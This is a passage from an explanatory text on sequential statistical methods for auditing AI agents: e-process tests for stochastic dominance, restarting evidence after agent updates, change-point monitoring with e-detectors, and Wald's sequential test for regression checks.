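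When the possible outcomes are few and known, the auditor can solve this problem by opening a separate account for each threshold z below the best outcome. She reverses the bets, so that the account at z grows when only A ends at or below z. She uses the smallest balance as her evidence that C dominates. If C does not dominate, the bets at some threshold are not in her favour, and the smallest balance can't exceed the balance there. In the long run, no other valid method lets her gather evidence meaningfully faster.

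For the true claim that the chosen action dominates the alternative, the figures with independent pairs and the best bets are as follows.

| Threshold | Best bet | Pairs needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.36 | 330 |
| 0 | 0.22 | 270 |
| 50 | 0.26 | 225 |

The lowest threshold is again the slowest. The average for the whole test is above 330 because the auditor has to wait for the last account to reach 20. She can close each account once it reaches 20, since a false finding still requires the account at the bad threshold to have reached 20 at some point.

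The accounts all grow only if there is a gap in C's favour at every threshold, so with continuous outcomes she again has to restrict the range in advance. She can then use bands that hold at all times, and declare dominance once C's upper band is below A's lower band throughout the range. The false alarm guarantee holds regardless, but she can be sure of eventually declaring dominance only if the true gap stays above some minimum across the range. If the curves touch within the range, as in the bank-error example, monitoring could go on forever, so she should set a budget and report "undecided" when it runs out. Testing for almost dominance would avoid this difficulty, but Arnold and colleagues describe powerful sequential tests of it as an open problem.

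She should also check which null hypothesis a published method actually tests. Arnold and colleagues point out that one earlier sequential test, proposed for the null of dominance, rejects only if C looks worse at every threshold. It has no power when the curves cross, so it would never detect the risky variant.

### When the agent changes during monitoring

Updating the agent usually changes both CDFs, because the same agent completes the task after either action. The old rollouts are then outdated for the alternative as well as the chosen action.

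If the auditor carries on with the same evidence, the test is still valid for the broader null that C dominates A under every version of the agent. A rejection shows that dominance failed under at least one version, but not which. Suppose the evidence against the old version had reached 15 when the developer fixed the problem. A little bad luck could then push it past 20, and the auditor would blame the new version for the old one's fault. Keeping the old evidence can also delay detection. If the old version was sound and the evidence had fallen to 0.01, the auditor would need about 385 pairs instead of 150 to expose a new version that lost money 20% of the time.

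Restarting the evidence at 1 avoids both errors. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) does this for benchmarks that grow over time. It freezes the list of questions between updates, starts a new e-process at each update and divides the 5% level among the periods. In its simulation, a benchmark grew from 40 items to 70 and then 100, with a third of the level for each of the three periods. The same split would raise the auditor's limit from 20 to 60 and the number of pairs by about 37%. She needs to divide the level only if she wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm across all versions. If she issues a separate report on each version, she can use the full 5% for each.

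When she doesn't know how many updates will follow, she can give the first version half of the level, the next a quarter, and so on. The tenth version has a limit of about 20,000 and needs 3.3 times as many pairs as it would with a limit of 20. This would soon become impractical for an agent that changes every week. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) considers agents that rewrite their own code or prompts, where every round produces an update to check. It uses an automated judge to reduce the number of human labels, but warns that a judge can overstate an update's gain if the judge has the same biases as the signal used to develop that update.

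An agent can change without notice. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a deployed system can drift because of its model, tools, retrieved material or rules for refusing requests. It treats monitoring as change-point detection, which looks for the moment when a stream of scores departs from its baseline. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) mentions a version called an e-detector, which uses e-processes. One way to build it is to open a new one-dollar account with every pair, keep all the old ones running and raise an alarm when the total reaches, say, $10,000. An account opened just after a change carries no losses from before the change.

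The guarantee is instead that, while dominance holds, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 10,000 pairs, because the expected total after n pairs is at most n. A monitor that runs for years will still raise occasional false alarms, so the auditor should respond to each alarm with a fresh test.

### Comparison with regression testing

Software developers already use sequential tests to check whether an update has made an agent worse. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an agent that routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider silently changes the model. With a fixed sample, detecting a ten-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 a run, checking a suite of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 each time. One hundred runs is about right for detecting a fall from a known pass rate of 90% to 80%. If the developer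 also has to estimate the old rate, the usual formula gives about 215 runs of each version.

Bhardwaj reduces the number of runs with the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. To compare pass rates of 90% and 80%, the tester starts with 1 and multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 after each pass and by 0.2/0.1 after each failure. With a 5% limit on false alarms and a 10% limit on missed regressions, the tester reports a regression if the product reaches about 18 and clears the update if it falls to about 0.105. This takes about 54 runs on average, whether the true rate is 90% or 80%. In Bhardwaj's experiments with five models and three scenarios, the test needed 78% fewer runs than a fixed sample. A reduction that large is plausible when the true pass rate is far from both rates being compared.

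*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that an e-process built from likelihood ratios is the same as Wald's test without the lower limit. In a regression test, reaching the lower limit means the update can be accepted. The betting test for dominance also has no lower limit, so it can't confirm that an agent's decisions dominate the alternatives. An auditor can stop when the evidence against dominance becomes very small without raising the false alarm rate, but this only means that she hasn't found a violation.

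A pass rate also measures results at only one threshold. Suppose a run passes if the customer recovers any money, and an update changes an agent's results from those of the alternative to those of the risky variant. The pass rate would rise from 60% to 75%, so the update would pass the regression test even though customers would lose 50 dollars more often. Bhardwaj's other method compares the agent's recorded steps before and after the update. It caught 86% of regressions in an experiment where pass/fail testing caught none, but a change in an agent's steps doesn't necessarily make it worse. The betting test, with the new version as C and the old one as A, would check for harm at every threshold, but it would need thousands of pairs to detect a rise in losses this small.
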